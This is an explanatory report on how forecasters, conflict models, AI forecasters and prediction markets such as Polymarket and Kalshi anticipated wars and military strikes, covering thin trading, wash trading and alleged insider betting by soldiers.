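| 12 December 2021 | 35% |
| 18 January 2022 | 52% |
| 31 January | 44% |
| 2 February | 49% |
| 12 February | 65% |
| 19 February | 75% |
| 22 February | 89% |

Russia invaded on 24 February. Metaculus describes this forecast as steadily increasing, although it fell by eight points in the second half of January. Still, it stood at about even odds or higher for more than a month before the war, when many specialists thought an invasion unlikely. According to *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, a survey of what those specialists wrote, they reasoned that an invasion would do Russia too much harm. They gave too little weight to the Russian leadership's growing willingness to take risks and its poor information about Ukraine.

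The jump to 65% followed a public warning. On 11 February the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that an invasion could begin any day, possibly before the Beijing Olympics ended on 20 February, and urged Americans to leave Ukraine within 48 hours. When a reporter asked whether an invasion had become more likely, he said "it's hard to assign percentage probabilities to any of this" (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki*, 2022). He added that officials could not pinpoint the day or hour and had no evidence of a final order. A few days later the White House said that the invasion could begin that week.

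Alexander at first ignored Sullivan's warning because he didn't know what evidence lay behind it, then saw that forecasters on several platforms had changed their forecasts substantially because of it. The platforms were largely turning government statements into a percentage. *900 Forecasters on Whether Russia Will Invade Ukraine*, a Metaculus post from about 18 February, lists the signals its users were watching, nearly all of which were already in the news: Russian units in attack positions, the American embassy's move out of Kyiv, 34 countries telling their citizens to leave, and President Biden's statement that day that he was "convinced" Russia had decided to attack. The community's forecast was then 79% and, like the price moves before the strikes of June 2025, was mostly a summary of public news. It helped people who could not tell how seriously to take a government that declined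 to give a percentage.

Metaculus' other figure, the Metaculus Prediction, gave a weaker warning. It weights forecasters by their record and then moves the result closer to 0% or 100%. On the same day it stood at 65%, 14 points below the plain median. One war can't show which method is better, but forecasters earn good records largely on questions where nothing dramatic happens, and they may have learned to be slow to expect dramatic events.

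The betting sites were further behind. In mid-February, when the main platforms ranged from about 48% to 60%, Manifold, which uses play money, was at 36%. Insight Prediction, a new real-money site that reported $93,000 invested, was at 22%. Manifold barely reached 50% before the invasion. Insight Prediction was at 78% on the eve of the invasion, after nearly $400,000 in trades, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022). Both sites were young and small, so this is weak evidence against markets in general, but it does show that having money at stake isn't enough to make a price accurate.

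The platforms are hard to rank because each asked a different question. The question on INFER, which later became the RAND Forecasting Initiative, required at least 50,000 Russian troops to enter Ukraine by the end of the year. Good Judgment Open, the company's public site, used a question by the user Nick-Nolan (2021), *Between 30 December 2021 and 31 May 2022, will NATO*, about whether NATO or one of its members would accuse Russia of invading. The final forecasts are weak evidence of foresight because both questions ended after the invasion had begun. Good Judgment Open's crowd finished at 100%, but its question closed on 24 February with the invasion under way. The crowd in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021) finished at 89%, and that question settled four days after the attack began.

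Clay Graubard, a master's student at Oxford who ran a small forecasting website, charted the platforms' odds side by side during the crisis. The blog Astral Codex Ten judged from his chart that Good Judgment's superforecasters reacted most to news, while INFER's forecast hardly reacted and drifted slowly upwards throughout. The blog wasn't sure whether reacting was a virtue. Everyone who raised their forecast early looks wise in hindsight because the war did happen.

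### Knowing the month and missing the day

A forecast of 89% for an invasion in 2022 has the same ambiguity about timing as a contract with a December deadline. If the risk had been the same every day, 89% on 22 February would have meant a 1% to 2% chance of an invasion in the next two days. Readers instead inferred the timing from reasoning about the troops. Astral Codex Ten argued that Russia could not keep its army massed at the border indefinitely, so an invasion would come soon or probably not at all.

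One Metaculus question was about the date. On 6 February johnnycaffeine (2022), in *If Russia invades Ukraine in 2022, when will the invasion be acknowledged*, asked when Russia or the United Nations would acknowledge an invasion if one came. The community's median answer was 25 February, about 29 hours after the true time. That is very close, but it was the last median before the question settled, and Vladimir Putin had announced on 21 February that Russian "peacekeepers" would enter the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine. The same median would have been much more impressive on the day the question opened than on 23 February, when it would have been a reasonable reading of the news.

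Russia's invasion of Ukraine was a favourable case for any forecaster because it was far from sudden. More than 100,000 troops had gathered over several months, visible to commercial satellites, and a government with good intelligence was publishing its conclusions in the hope of preventing the war.

Forecasters had less warning of the fall of Kabul in August 2021. Hanania (2022), in *Lessons from Forecasting the Ukraine*, recalls that until a week before the Taliban took the city, Metaculus gave a 60% chance that they would do so by 2026. Assuming a constant weekly risk over those four-plus years, that implies a chance of about 0.4% for the following week. Hanania, a commentator who had given a 55% chance of a fall by the end of 2021, thought the Metaculus crowd had still done better than the foreign policy experts. The crowd was right that the Taliban would probably win but did not foresee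 how soon.

Once the war in Ukraine had begun, forecasters on the platforms quickly corrected a bad initial estimate. On the first day, Metaculus users gave as much as a 90% chance that Kyiv would fall by 1 April. It was 69% on 28 February, 14% two weeks later according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022), and 2% a week after that. The chance would have fallen as the deadline neared even if the daily risk had stayed the same, but only from 69% to about 48% by 14 March. The rest of that drop came from forecasters changing their minds about the Ukrainian army. *The Russia-Ukraine War*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how leading military experts foresaw the attack but also badly misjudged how it would go.

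### Models that cover every country

Volunteers forecast only the questions someone thinks to ask, while conflict-warning models cover every country, including those nobody is worried about. These models learn from past data which measurements tend to come before fighting. One example is the model of leadership changes that flagged Thailand in 2014. Another is ViEWS, which researchers at Uppsala University in Sweden started. It forecasts deaths from fighting in each country month by month, up to three years ahead.

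The best single predictor of violence next month is violence this month. That predictor is missing in countries that have been at peace for decades, where a warning would be most useful. The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call predicting outbreaks in such countries the hard problem of conflict prediction. Their software sorts newspaper articles about a country into topics, and their model learns which changes in the usual mix of topics come before an outbreak. Comparing each country with its own past keeps the model from merely listing the countries that have had wars before.

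Outbreaks of fighting in peaceful countries are hard to predict, even with a good model, because they are rare. Suppose fighting breaks out in these countries in one of every 1,000 months, and a model flags 80% of the months with an outbreak and 5% of those without. Out of 10,000 months, it would flag 8 of the 10 outbreaks and about 500 quiet months, so roughly one alarm in 60 would be right. With the same detection and false-alarm rates in countries where fighting comes in one month out of five, four alarms in five would be right.

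A foreign ministry can use these systems to decide where to send its diplomats over the next year. But a forecast by country and month can't identify the night of an airstrike, and its inputs often change too slowly to reflect a recent cabinet decision. A model that relies on recent violence may also fail to show when an existing conflict will escalate. Ukraine had been fighting Russian-backed separatists in the Donbas since 2014, so such a model would have rated it dangerous year after year, although Russia did not launch its full-scale invasion until 2022.

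### AI forecasters

Language models could in principle combine the strengths of people and statistical systems, since they can read the news from every country every hour. Testing them on past events is difficult because a model may have read about the outcome in its training data. ForecastBench avoids this problem by asking about future events and scoring the answers once the outcomes are known. In its first results, published in *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo performed about as well as the median forecast from a survey of people with little or no forecasting experience. The models did significantly worse than superforecasters, even when given news and, on questions taken from markets, the crowd's own forecast. Far stronger models have since replaced both, so these results are a baseline for measuring progress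 and don't show how well current AI can forecast.

In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Good Judgment disputes later claims that AI has overtaken superforecasters. The company says that comparing scores from different sets of questions can't establish this, because people and models would have to forecast the same questions at the same time with the same information. It has invited the leading AI laboratories to such a contest and says that none has accepted. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but its point about method is correct.

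Even a fair contest might not measure how well an AI can time a strike. Fan and colleagues note that benchmarks of language-model forecasters score forecasts or simulated trades on one Polymarket contract at a time. An AI that thinks a strike is likely some time this year and one that has worked out that it will come this weekend could both put 75% on the December contract and get the same score when it settles. To tell them apart, a test would have to collect a probability for every deadline in a series of contracts and compare those probabilities with a constant daily risk, as Fan and colleagues did with prices. It would also have to include crises that ended without an attack, or an AI that expects one every weekend would win.

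## Thin trading

Collecting a price for every deadline is useful only if each price reflects more than one or two people's trades. On much of Polymarket, prices don't meet that standard, and contracts on strikes and raids are especially prone to this problem.

Polymarket and Kalshi each run an order book, a list of the offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. The spread is the gap between the highest price any buyer offers and the lowest price any seller will take. Depth is the number of shares traders are offering to buy or sell at or near those prices. Price impact is how far a purchase or sale of a given size moves the price. A liquid market has a narrow spread, a deep book and a small price impact.

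Newspapers usually quote a contract's volume, which is the total traded since it opened. A contract with $50 million of trades over two months can still have almost nothing on offer at five in the morning on the day of a raid.

### Moving a price from 10 to 25 cents

Suppose a contract on a strike within the next week last traded at 10 cents. The highest offer to buy a Yes share is 8 cents, and these are the offers to sell:

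| Price of a Yes share | Shares on offer | Cost of buying them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 2,000 | $200 |
| 12 cents | 3,000 | $360 |
| 15 cents | 4,000 | $600 |
| 20 cents | 5,000 | $1,000 |
| 25 cents | 2,000 | $500 |
| 35 cents | 3,000 | $1,050 |

A trader who thinks the chance of a strike is 30% buys every share offered at 25 cents or less. The trader gets 16,000 shares for $2,660, an average of 16.6 cents each, and the last traded price is now 25 cents.

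One person has changed the price, and a holder who wanted to sell immediately would still get only 8 cents. Somebody who sees only the new price would infer that the chance of a strike had risen from 10% to 25%, and the daily risk from 1.5% to 4%. They would probably also think the crowd had learned something. The trader may have good evidence or none, or may be moving the price on purpose.

Real order books can be just as uneven. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) describes a Kalshi contract from May 2025 on whether US consumer prices had risen by more than 0.3% in April. Its last trade was at 28 cents. Sellers offered $33.60 worth of Yes shares at 32 cents and $3,336 worth at 33 cents. A buyer with $35 could therefore have raised the last price by five cents, but would have needed over $3,300 more to raise it by another cent.

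Thin trading can also leave a price unchanged. *Topological Compression of Prediction Market Belief States for Event Forecasting* (2026) calls a price stale if it stays the same despite public news that should change it. The conflict study by Fan and colleagues used each contract's last trade as its price and, when reading a deadline ladder, accepted trades up to three days old, which is a long time in a crisis.

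### Average markets and typical ones

Most Polymarket contracts attract very little money. ACDC counted 435,672 markets that settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026:

| Money traded per market | All subjects | Politics only |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $5,817 | $26,521 |
| Average | $108,866 | $806,346 |

The average political market drew thirty times as much trading as the median one, because a few huge markets pull up the average. The $2,660 purchase above would be a tenth of the median political market's lifetime trading. Military and defence markets averaged about $843,000. ACDC gives no median for them, but if they are as lopsided as political markets in general, their median was less than $30,000.

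Trading on Kalshi is similarly thin. Its median contract drew $8,982 of trading in data from Bürgi and colleagues, which run to April 2025 and exclude contracts with less than $1,000 of trading. The median trade was $35.

Even a very large volume can come mostly from small bets. Traders had staked more than $115 million since mid-January on whether Ayatollah Khamenei would cease to be Iran's supreme leader, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Iran Bets Expose Limits of Prediction Markets for Wall Street* (2026) reports an analysis showing that small bettors dominated that contract. Jin's *Prediction markets show limits in 'Iran-related betting'* adds from the same analysis that 90% of the bettors staked $1,000 or less, and that ten large accounts bought only after the news had pushed the odds above 90%, so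 their trades added volume but no warning.

A wrong price can last if nobody with a large account will trade before the news. But small bettors are not necessarily bad forecasters, and the 90% figure counts people, so the other 10% may have supplied most of the money.

In other markets a few accounts supply most of the volume. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026) found that 1% of accounts accounted for 68% of the midterm betting on Polymarket. A market's total volume doesn't show whether the bets came from a few accounts or many.

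Reported volume also depends on how it is counted. By mid-October 2025 people had traded 29.0 billion Polymarket contracts for $15.5 billion, so counting each contract at its one-dollar face value gives nearly twice the volume of counting the money paid. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) also found that records with the exchange's own addresses as a party made up 50% to 55% of nominal volume, and excluded them.

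### What the order books look like

*The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) measured liquidity directly by recording Polymarket's order books and matching them to trades on the blockchain. It covered 600 markets from 28 February to 27 March 2026: the 100 with the most trading, and 500 drawn at random from those with at least 100 trades.

For contracts between 40 and 60 cents, the median spread was 4% of the price, or about two cents. It was 13% for contracts between 10 and 20 cents and 18% for those below 10 cents. Someone who buys a 5-cent contract and sells it a minute later typically loses nearly a fifth of their money. A trader who thinks the price should be 5.5 cents has little reason to buy, so small errors in the prices of unlikely events persist. The estimates for cheap contracts are rough because they come from only 33 markets below 10 cents and 18 between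 10 and 20 cents.

Depth was spread almost evenly over the ten best prices on each side, with about 14% at the best price, so a large buyer usually has to pay worse and worse prices. The typical market had the equivalent of about 32 equally active accounts posting offers, but a tenth of markets had the equivalent of eight or fewer.

In Dubach's regression, a market with twice the volume had about a third more depth in its order book, and one that had been open twice as long had about a sixth more. Once Dubach allowed for volume, age and price, the time left until a market closed made no difference to its depth. This suggests that a contract with two days to run is thin because it is new and little traded, not because its deadline is near. But the regression compares markets on one date, so it can't show how a single order book changes as its deadline approaches.

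The biggest political market, Polymarket's 2024 presidential contract, became much harder to move as it aged. The price impact of trades fell more than tenfold over ten months, according to research cited in *Price as Focal Point* (2026). The same paper finds that the price influenced public debate most from June to August, while it was still easy to move. Contracts on a crisis also get their headlines early, and most last less than ten months.

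Estimating price impact requires knowing whether the buyer or the seller started each trade, which Polymarket's public feed doesn't record. Guesses based on the feed matched the blockchain only 59% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. In one week, using these guesses instead of blockchain data reversed the sign of the estimated price impact in 60% of the markets that Dubach could compare.

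### Wash trading

A wash trade is a trade between accounts acting together that leaves their positions unchanged and inflates volume. US law forbids it. According to *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026), it was attractive on Polymarket because the exchange didn't check identities or charge trading fees, and because users expected it to give heavy traders a new digital token.

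One method looks for groups of accounts that mostly trade with each other. Each account starts with a score between 0 and 1 for how consistently it closes its positions. The method then repeatedly resets each score to the midpoint between its starting value and the average score of the accounts it trades with, until the scores settle. An honest market maker, which profits by offering to both buy and sell, closes nearly every position and so starts near 1. If its customers score about 0.1, its own score settles near 0.55, while accounts that close every position and trade only with each other stay at 1.

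By this method, nearly 25% of Polymarket's volume up to October 2025 looked like wash trading. The weekly proportion peaked at almost 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and was back at about 20% in early October. Over the whole period, the proportion was 45% in sport, 17% in elections and 12% in politics. Fan and colleagues applied the method to the conflict markets they studied and flagged 13.8% of the shares traded.

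Other methods find much less wash trading. Dubach counted only accounts that traded with themselves, or pairs that traded and then swapped roles within about four minutes, and found a median of 1% per market and a maximum of 22%. *Polymarket-v1 Database* looked for trades that form closed loops and found practically none in its comparison of subjects. Sirolly and colleagues tested a loop-based method from earlier research and found that it missed much of the activity, because an outsider often takes one of the trades and breaks the loop. Their higher figure is probably more accurate, but nobody has a confirmed list of wash trades to check it against.

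Fortune (2025) quotes Yash Kanoria, one of the paper's authors, as saying that wash trading "doesn't add liquidity or information to the market". But it misleads people who take high volume as a sign of many traders, and Polymarket's home page ranks markets by the past day's volume by default. A wash trade can also set the displayed price if it is the last trade, so Fan and colleagues removed wash trades before reading any prices.

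### Why contracts on sudden events are thin

Exchanges divide the betting on a crisis among many deadlines. Michigan Public (2026) reports that half a billion dollars went into Polymarket's contracts on when the United States would strike Iran. That averages about $8 million for each of the 63 deadlines. But most of the dozens of Iran contracts still open after the strike had little volume, while several had drawn tens of millions of dollars combined, according to Finance Magnates' *US Military Action Against Iran Exposes Split Between Polymarket and Kalshi Models*.

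Markets on smaller conflicts are divided into shorter periods. ACDC examined 56 markets on Israeli attacks on Yemen in September 2025, and 34 of them covered a single day. The median price of a Yes share in those 34 was 4 cents, and Dubach found a typical spread of 18% at prices that low.

More than a third of the events that Fan and colleagues dated had a main contract less than a week old, which left little time for a deep order book to form.

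Market makers also have reason to stay away because some buyers may know the plan. Suppose a market maker thinks a strike contract is worth 10 cents, and offers to buy at 8 and sell at 12. Each sale to an ordinary bettor earns 2 cents on average. A sale to somebody who knows that the strike is coming loses 88 cents, because the market maker must pay a dollar for a share sold at 12. It takes 44 ordinary sales to make up for that loss, so if more than about one buyer in 45 knows the plan, the market maker has to charge more or stop selling. For a contract worth 50 cents, with offers at 48 and 52, it takes only 24. The danger is greatest in cheap contracts on events that a few people decide in secret. Dubach thinks this lopsided risk is the likelier reason for the wide spreads on cheap contracts, but the data are also consistent with bettors simply liking long odds.

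### Does more money mean better warning?

In theory, liquidity should make prices more accurate because traders can earn more from research. Suppose a researcher could learn from satellite pictures that the chance of a strike was 30%, at a cost of $5,000. In the order book above, buying every share offered at up to 25 cents would bring an expected profit of $2,140 (16,000 shares worth 30 cents each, less $2,660), so nobody would buy the pictures. In a book ten times as deep, the expected profit would be $21,400.

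One case in Crane and Strumpf's October 2026 study of election markets, for which Kalshi supplied data, fits this theory. Kalshi's 24 House contracts opened only six days before the 2024 vote and drew just under $10,000 each. Their average Brier score was 0.241, hardly better than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% for every race, while the polling site FiveThirtyEight scored 0.192. Kalshi beat FiveThirtyEight in only four of the districts. In nineteen Senate races, whose contracts drew about $530,000 each, Kalshi scored 0.090 and FiveThirtyEight 0.094.

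The median Kalshi contract attracts about $10,000, so a result for contracts of that size would be relevant to many markets. But the result comes from one week, when a single national swing could have made markets wrong in many districts at once. According to the paper, the sample is too small to separate the effect of thin trading from that of a bad week.

Conflict contracts fit the theory less well, since heavier trading was not associated with earlier warning in Fan and colleagues' regression. Trading volume may still have an effect, because they followed only the most heavily traded contract for each event, which left out the thinnest ones.

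An older study, *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency* (Tetlock, 2008), is closer to a direct test because it measured liquidity itself. Tetlock recorded order books every half hour from 2003 to 2006 on TradeSports, the exchange that had listed the contracts on Saddam Hussein. The study compared the prices of one-day contracts on sport and share indices with the outcomes. Prices in liquid markets were no better calibrated than prices in illiquid ones, and were worse at separating likely events from unlikely ones.

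Tetlock's explanation is that many people leave standing offers without thinking about who might accept them. Suppose somebody offers 50,000 Yes shares at 12 cents, and an embassy starts to evacuate while they are asleep. Better-informed traders buy at 12 cents, but the price can't rise until they have bought all 50,000, so the deep order book keeps the price stale.

These findings are compatible if a market needs some minimum of trading for its price to be informative, and trading beyond that helps little. Tetlock excluded markets with less than $100 of trading or a spread above 10% of the payout, and Fan and colleagues sampled only each event's busiest contract, so both probably studied mostly markets above that minimum. Many of the House contracts may have been below it.

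The kind of missing information probably matters too. In a House race, money can pay somebody to read local polls more carefully. Before a raid, the missing fact is a secret that honest research can't uncover. If so, more money would improve prices more for contracts on a slowly building war than for those on a surprise strike. Nobody has tested this. A good test would record the order book of every contract on a ladder, including those on events that never happened, and compare its depth with the size of the later error.

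### Subsidies, automated market makers and fewer deadlines

The economist Robin Hanson, who helped to design the Pentagon's cancelled market, proposed replacing the missing trader with a formula. His automated market maker always quotes a price for both sides, and a sponsor covers its losses. If it has sold *y* Yes shares and *n* No shares, the price of Yes is

e^(*y*/*b*) / (e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*)).

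The sponsor chooses *b*, which sets the market's depth. A larger *b* gives more liquidity but raises the sponsor's maximum cost, which is known in advance (*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, 2026).

Moving the price from *p* to *q* costs a trader *b* × ln((1 − *p*) / (1 − *q*)). For a move from 10 to 25 cents to cost $2,660, as in the order book above, *b* must be about 14,600. A sponsor who opens the market at 10 cents then loses at most about $34,000 if the strike happens and $1,500 if it doesn't. Making the price ten times as expensive to move multiplies both maximum losses by ten.

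Polymarket began with an automated market maker and switched to an order book, as prediction markets in general did once people were trading enough. Automated market makers therefore make most sense for contracts that would otherwise have no offers at all. They guarantee that a trader with information can act on it, but there may be no such trader. They also pay whoever moves the price in the right direction, which in a contract on a raid could be someone who has seen the military orders.

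Exchanges can pay people to post offers, as Kalshi does through a liquidity incentive scheme and a programme for market makers. *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (2026) proposes a way to measure how such payments affect prices, but tests it only on synthetic data. The existing evidence is mildly discouraging. Tetlock found no gain in accuracy from deeper order books, and cites theoretical models in which subsidised liquidity makes prices react too little to news.

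Listing fewer deadlines would concentrate the money at no cost to the exchange, but prices would then give less information about the date. The extra deadlines may also do no harm. In Fan and colleagues' regression, prices the day before were not clearly higher or lower for events with a ladder of deadlines than for events without one.

An automated market maker could cover all 63 deadlines with one subsidy by running a single market on which period the strike falls in, with "no strike" as a 64th outcome. If all outcomes start equally likely, the sponsor's maximum loss is *b* × ln 64, or about 4.2*b*. With 63 separate Yes/No markets that each open at 50 cents, the sponsor could lose up to 63 × *b* × ln 2, or about 44*b*, for the same depth in every deadline contract. None of the conflict studies reports an exchange trying this.

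## Trading on inside information

Market makers avoid contracts on raids, or charge more for them, because a buyer may have seen the plan. Some economists consider such a buyer the best source of warning a market could have.

Informed trading is trading on better information than the price reflects. An analyst who buys satellite pictures of an air base, counts the refuelling aircraft and bets on a strike is an informed trader and breaks no law. Insider trading is informed trading on confidential information that the trader had a duty not to use. A pilot who bets on the same strike after being briefed on it is an insider. A waiter who overhears the pilot is informed but probably not an insider, because the waiter hasn't promised anyone to keep the secret. All three buy Yes shares, so an observer can't distinguish them from the price alone.

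### The case for letting insiders trade

Robin Hanson, who helped design the Pentagon's cancelled market, has long argued that prediction markets should tolerate insiders. Bans on insider trading in shares are meant to protect ordinary investors, who would put less money into companies if better-informed people kept taking it from them. A prediction market exists to produce information, so banning the people who have the most of it undermines that purpose. Employers could still punish staff who break a promise of secrecy.

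Insider trading can warn the public of a military strike only if some people know about the strike beforehand and bet on it. Their bets must also move the price, and the public must notice and understand the move while there is still time to act.

In *Trading on Violence*, written just after the strike on Iran in February 2026, the economist Sethi is more worried about how the bets affect events. Someone can bet on a leader's removal and profit by helping to bring it about. Sethi quotes two writers who call nearly every market on whether someone keeps a job or appears in public "technically an assassination market". Polymarket's public ledger makes insider trading easy to notice, but it is hard to prevent because the ledger doesn't name traders.

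Hanson and Sethi could both be right, since a market can have more accurate prices and still do harm. A planner who has bet on a raid by the end of January has a reason to oppose a delay until February. The prosecutions so far allege that people profited from military decisions, but not that a bet changed any of those decisions.

### People who knew and bet

The strongest evidence of insider trading comes from criminal cases. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information*, Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US special forces soldier, was involved from about 8 December 2025 in planning the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. The indictment, unsealed in April 2026, says that he opened a Polymarket account on 26 December and then made about 13 bets, all on Yes, in contracts such as whether Maduro would be out of power by 31 January. The bets cost about $33,000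 and made a profit of about $410,000.

The indictment also alleges that Van Dyke tried to avoid detection by sending most of the money through a foreign cryptocurrency vault. On 6 January he allegedly asked Polymarket to delete the account, falsely claiming to have lost access to its email address.

Jury selection in Van Dyke's trial began in Manhattan on 7 December 2026. ABC News' *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (2026) calls it the first insider trading trial involving a prediction market. Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty and plans to argue that people did not widely regard such bets by military personnel as illegal or improper. A federal judge ruled that he can't contest a separate civil case by the CFTC, the US regulator, while he faces criminal charges, according to Law360's *Soldier Must Wait To Argue CFTC Case Over Maduro Trades*.

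Israeli prosecutors indicted an air force reservist and a civilian friend on 12 February 2026 for serious security offences, bribery and obstruction of justice. JNS's *After secret briefing, IAF reservist allegedly told friend to bet* describes an alleged scheme in which the reservist would supply the timing of attacks on Iran, the friend would place the bets, and they would split the profit. After a secret briefing before the attack of 13 June 2025, the reservist allegedly told the friend to expect the attack overnight and suggested a larger bet. Three winning bets made $152,331. The friend allegedly passed the messages on to five others by WhatsApp, warning that they could all go to jail if the information spread.

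The air force has discharged the reservist, and the state wants to confiscate the proceeds. The authorities also arrested an undisclosed number of other people, according to NPR's *Israel accuses two of using military secrets to place Polymarket bets* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli soldier arrested for placing Polymarket bets on attacks in Iran, Yemen* reports the arrest of another air force officer. In a similar case in May, an officer claimed that "the entire Israel Air Force is involved in gambling", although a suspect has an obvious motive to claim that the practice is widespread.

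In other cases, the accounts are suspicious but their owners are unknown. According to ACDC, eight accounts together made $1.8 million from winning longshot bets on the US strike of 21 June 2025, and one of them made nearly $500,000. Four of the eight had bought almost nothing but winning shares and sold at most 3% of them before settlement. Traders who are guessing usually sell some of their shares when the price rises from 10 to 90 cents, in case the news turns out to be wrong.

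Six new accounts together made about $1.2 million betting on the strike of 28 February 2026. Mitts and Ofir report in *From Iran to Taylor Swift* that the accounts bought at prices as low as 10 cents, and that one of them, Magamyman, made about $553,000 after first trading 71 minutes before the news. Sethi points out that all six may have had the same owner.

Well-timed bets don't always look like the work of an insider. In a joint investigation, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective and Der Standard describe a user called Skoobidoobnj, who staked nearly $9,000 in the ten hours before the June 2025 strike and won over $100,000. The account has kept betting on elections and headlines since, which looks more like the behavior of a keen gambler than of a soldier who cashes out and asks for the account to be deleted. But they also cite a Pentagon official who told CBS that there were "dozens" of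 cases similar to Van Dyke's. It is reasonable to conclude that some insiders in more than one country bet on military operations, but how many is much less certain.

### One strike, many winning bets

The most quoted estimate comes from ACDC's study of longshot bets, which it defined as at least $2,500 staked by one account within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less. ACDC counted 66,425 such bets in markets that settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. Overall, 14% won, compared with 23.5% in election markets and 51.8% in military and defence markets. If prices had matched how often the bets won, the win rate should have been below 35% in every subject.

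The difference is large, but the bets are not independent. The June 2025 strike settled the Saturday, Sunday and Monday contracts together, and all 19 longshot bets on them won. The only longshot bet on the Thursday and Friday contracts lost. The 95% success rate across these 20 bets therefore comes from a single bombing.

The evidence of insider trading is much weaker than a count of thousands of bets suggests, because many bets can depend on the same event. If every longshot bet on military matters had a 30% chance of winning without inside information, and the bets were spread evenly over only 5 independent events, there would be about a 16% chance that at least 52% of them won. The chance would be about 5% with 10 independent events and about 2% with 25.

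The number of independent events is probably closer to ten than to a thousand. More than a quarter of the $35 million staked on winning political longshots since 2021 came in the first ten weeks of 2026, which included the capture of Maduro and the strike on Iran.

Clustering makes the 52% unreliable, but it doesn't bias the figure upwards. If longshot bettors kept appearing in large numbers only before the crises that ended in a strike, they would know something that prices didn't reflect. The June 2025 pattern is an example. Testing whether it is typical would mean counting each event once and comparing the crises that ended in strikes with those that didn't.

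The measure is probably inflated partly because a bettor can win a longshot without foreseeing an attack. Someone who bought No at 22 cents on 14 January 2026, when the contract on a US strike on Iran by 31 January stood at 78 cents, won a longshot bet because the US did not strike by the deadline.

The other is timing. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective (ACDC) found that winning longshots outnumbered losing ones in five of the six two-hour periods in the last twelve hours before military markets closed. But it counted those hours back from settlement, which comes after the event, so some of the bets may have followed the news. For example, a user called 0xoracle bet on the destruction of Iran's Fordow nuclear site about an hour after the June 2025 attack, according to ACDC's investigation with Der Standard. The user bought more over the next few days at odds between a quarter and a third,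 while it was unclear how much the bombs had destroyed. The bet won over $13,000, and it required guessing what damage reports would show rather than knowing about the raid in advance.

ACDC says that longshot success alone can't identify an insider in any single market, because mispricing and luck can also produce it. For this reason, ACDC also looked at individual accounts. Accounts that won at least 90% of their longshots made up 18% of those betting on decisions by militaries, governments and other institutions, and 11% of those betting on elections, where inside information is scarce. The seven-point gap is consistent with insider trading but small, and an account that made one longshot bet and got lucky has a perfect record.

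### Choosing the winners and then measuring them

In August 2026 the Anti-Corruption Data Collective tried to separate likely insiders from skilled professionals. It examined 78,496 longshot bets by 12,355 accounts and looked for what it calls Orcas, accounts that bet on only one or two types of market and win at least 75% of their longshots. It found 152 Orcas in military markets, with more than $8 million in winnings. Their average return was 132%, while large traders and automated accounts had small losses.

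Much of that return follows from the definition. An account that wins 75% of equal-sized bets at 35 cents, and holds them to settlement, makes a 114% return. Chance can also produce Orcas. If 500 people each bet once on a military longshot with a 30% chance of winning, about 150 would win, and each would have a perfect record in one type of market.

Other clues are less circular. More than half of the Orcas placed their first longshot within two days of opening an account, and they converted their winnings into ordinary money more often than other longshot bettors. Van Dyke allegedly behaved similarly. These patterns would be stronger evidence if they were less common among losing accounts, since a crisis in the news also attracts many new gamblers who lose. The 152 accounts are a good list for investigators who can demand names, but a poor estimate of the number of insiders.

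Mitts and Ofir cast a wider net. They screened over 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026 and scored each pair of an account and a market on five signals:

- how large the bet was for that market
- how large it was for that trader
- how profitable it was
- how soon before the event it came
- how consistently it backed one side

One study flagged 210,718 pairs of traders and markets for possible insider trading. The flagged traders won 69.9% of the time, which was more than 60 standard deviations above what random reshuffling of the data produced. They made an estimated $143 million in unusual profit.

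The screen selects pairs partly for being profitable, so a high win rate among them is expected. A win rate also means little without the price, because people who buy shares at 70 cents should win 70% of the time. The average profit per flagged pair was only about $680, which is hard to reconcile with soldiers and ministers' aides profiting from secrets, although a careful insider might well bet small. Mitts and Ofir call $143 million almost certainly a lower bound because their method leaves out positions under $500 and anyone who limits their bets to avoid detection. But they also acknowledge that some of the patterns could be coincidence, and the figure is a lower bound only if nearly all the flagged traders were insiders.

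Gómez-Cram and co-authors studied which accounts make prices accurate. As *Information Leakage at Population Scale* summarises their work, they used every trade by 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and compared each account's record with what it would have earned by trading in random directions. They concluded that 3.14% of accounts, or about 54,000, are responsible for most of the movement of prices to the right level. Only 1,950 accounts were candidates for trading on secret information. Most of the traders who make prices informative therefore seem to use public information, and a market could lose its insiders but keep most of its accuracy. This conclusion is about Polymarket as a whole, and it may not apply to surprise raids, because honest traders can find out much less before them.

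### Whether the bets move the price

The large profits in these cases show how little the price had moved while the insiders were buying. If all of Van Dyke's bets won, a profit of about $410,000 on a stake of $33,000 means he bought about 443,000 shares at an average of 7.5 cents. If some lost, he paid even less on average for the winning shares. The account traded from 27 December to 2 January, and even on the last day the public had no reason to think that a raid was hours away.

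Insiders have a reason to hide what they know, which weakens the argument that their trading makes prices more accurate. An insider who knows about a raid profits by the difference between the price of each share and the dollar it pays out. Buying until the price reaches 90 cents alerts everyone to the raid but earns only 10 cents on the last share. The insider usually does better by buying slowly, spreading the purchases over several accounts and stopping before anyone notices.

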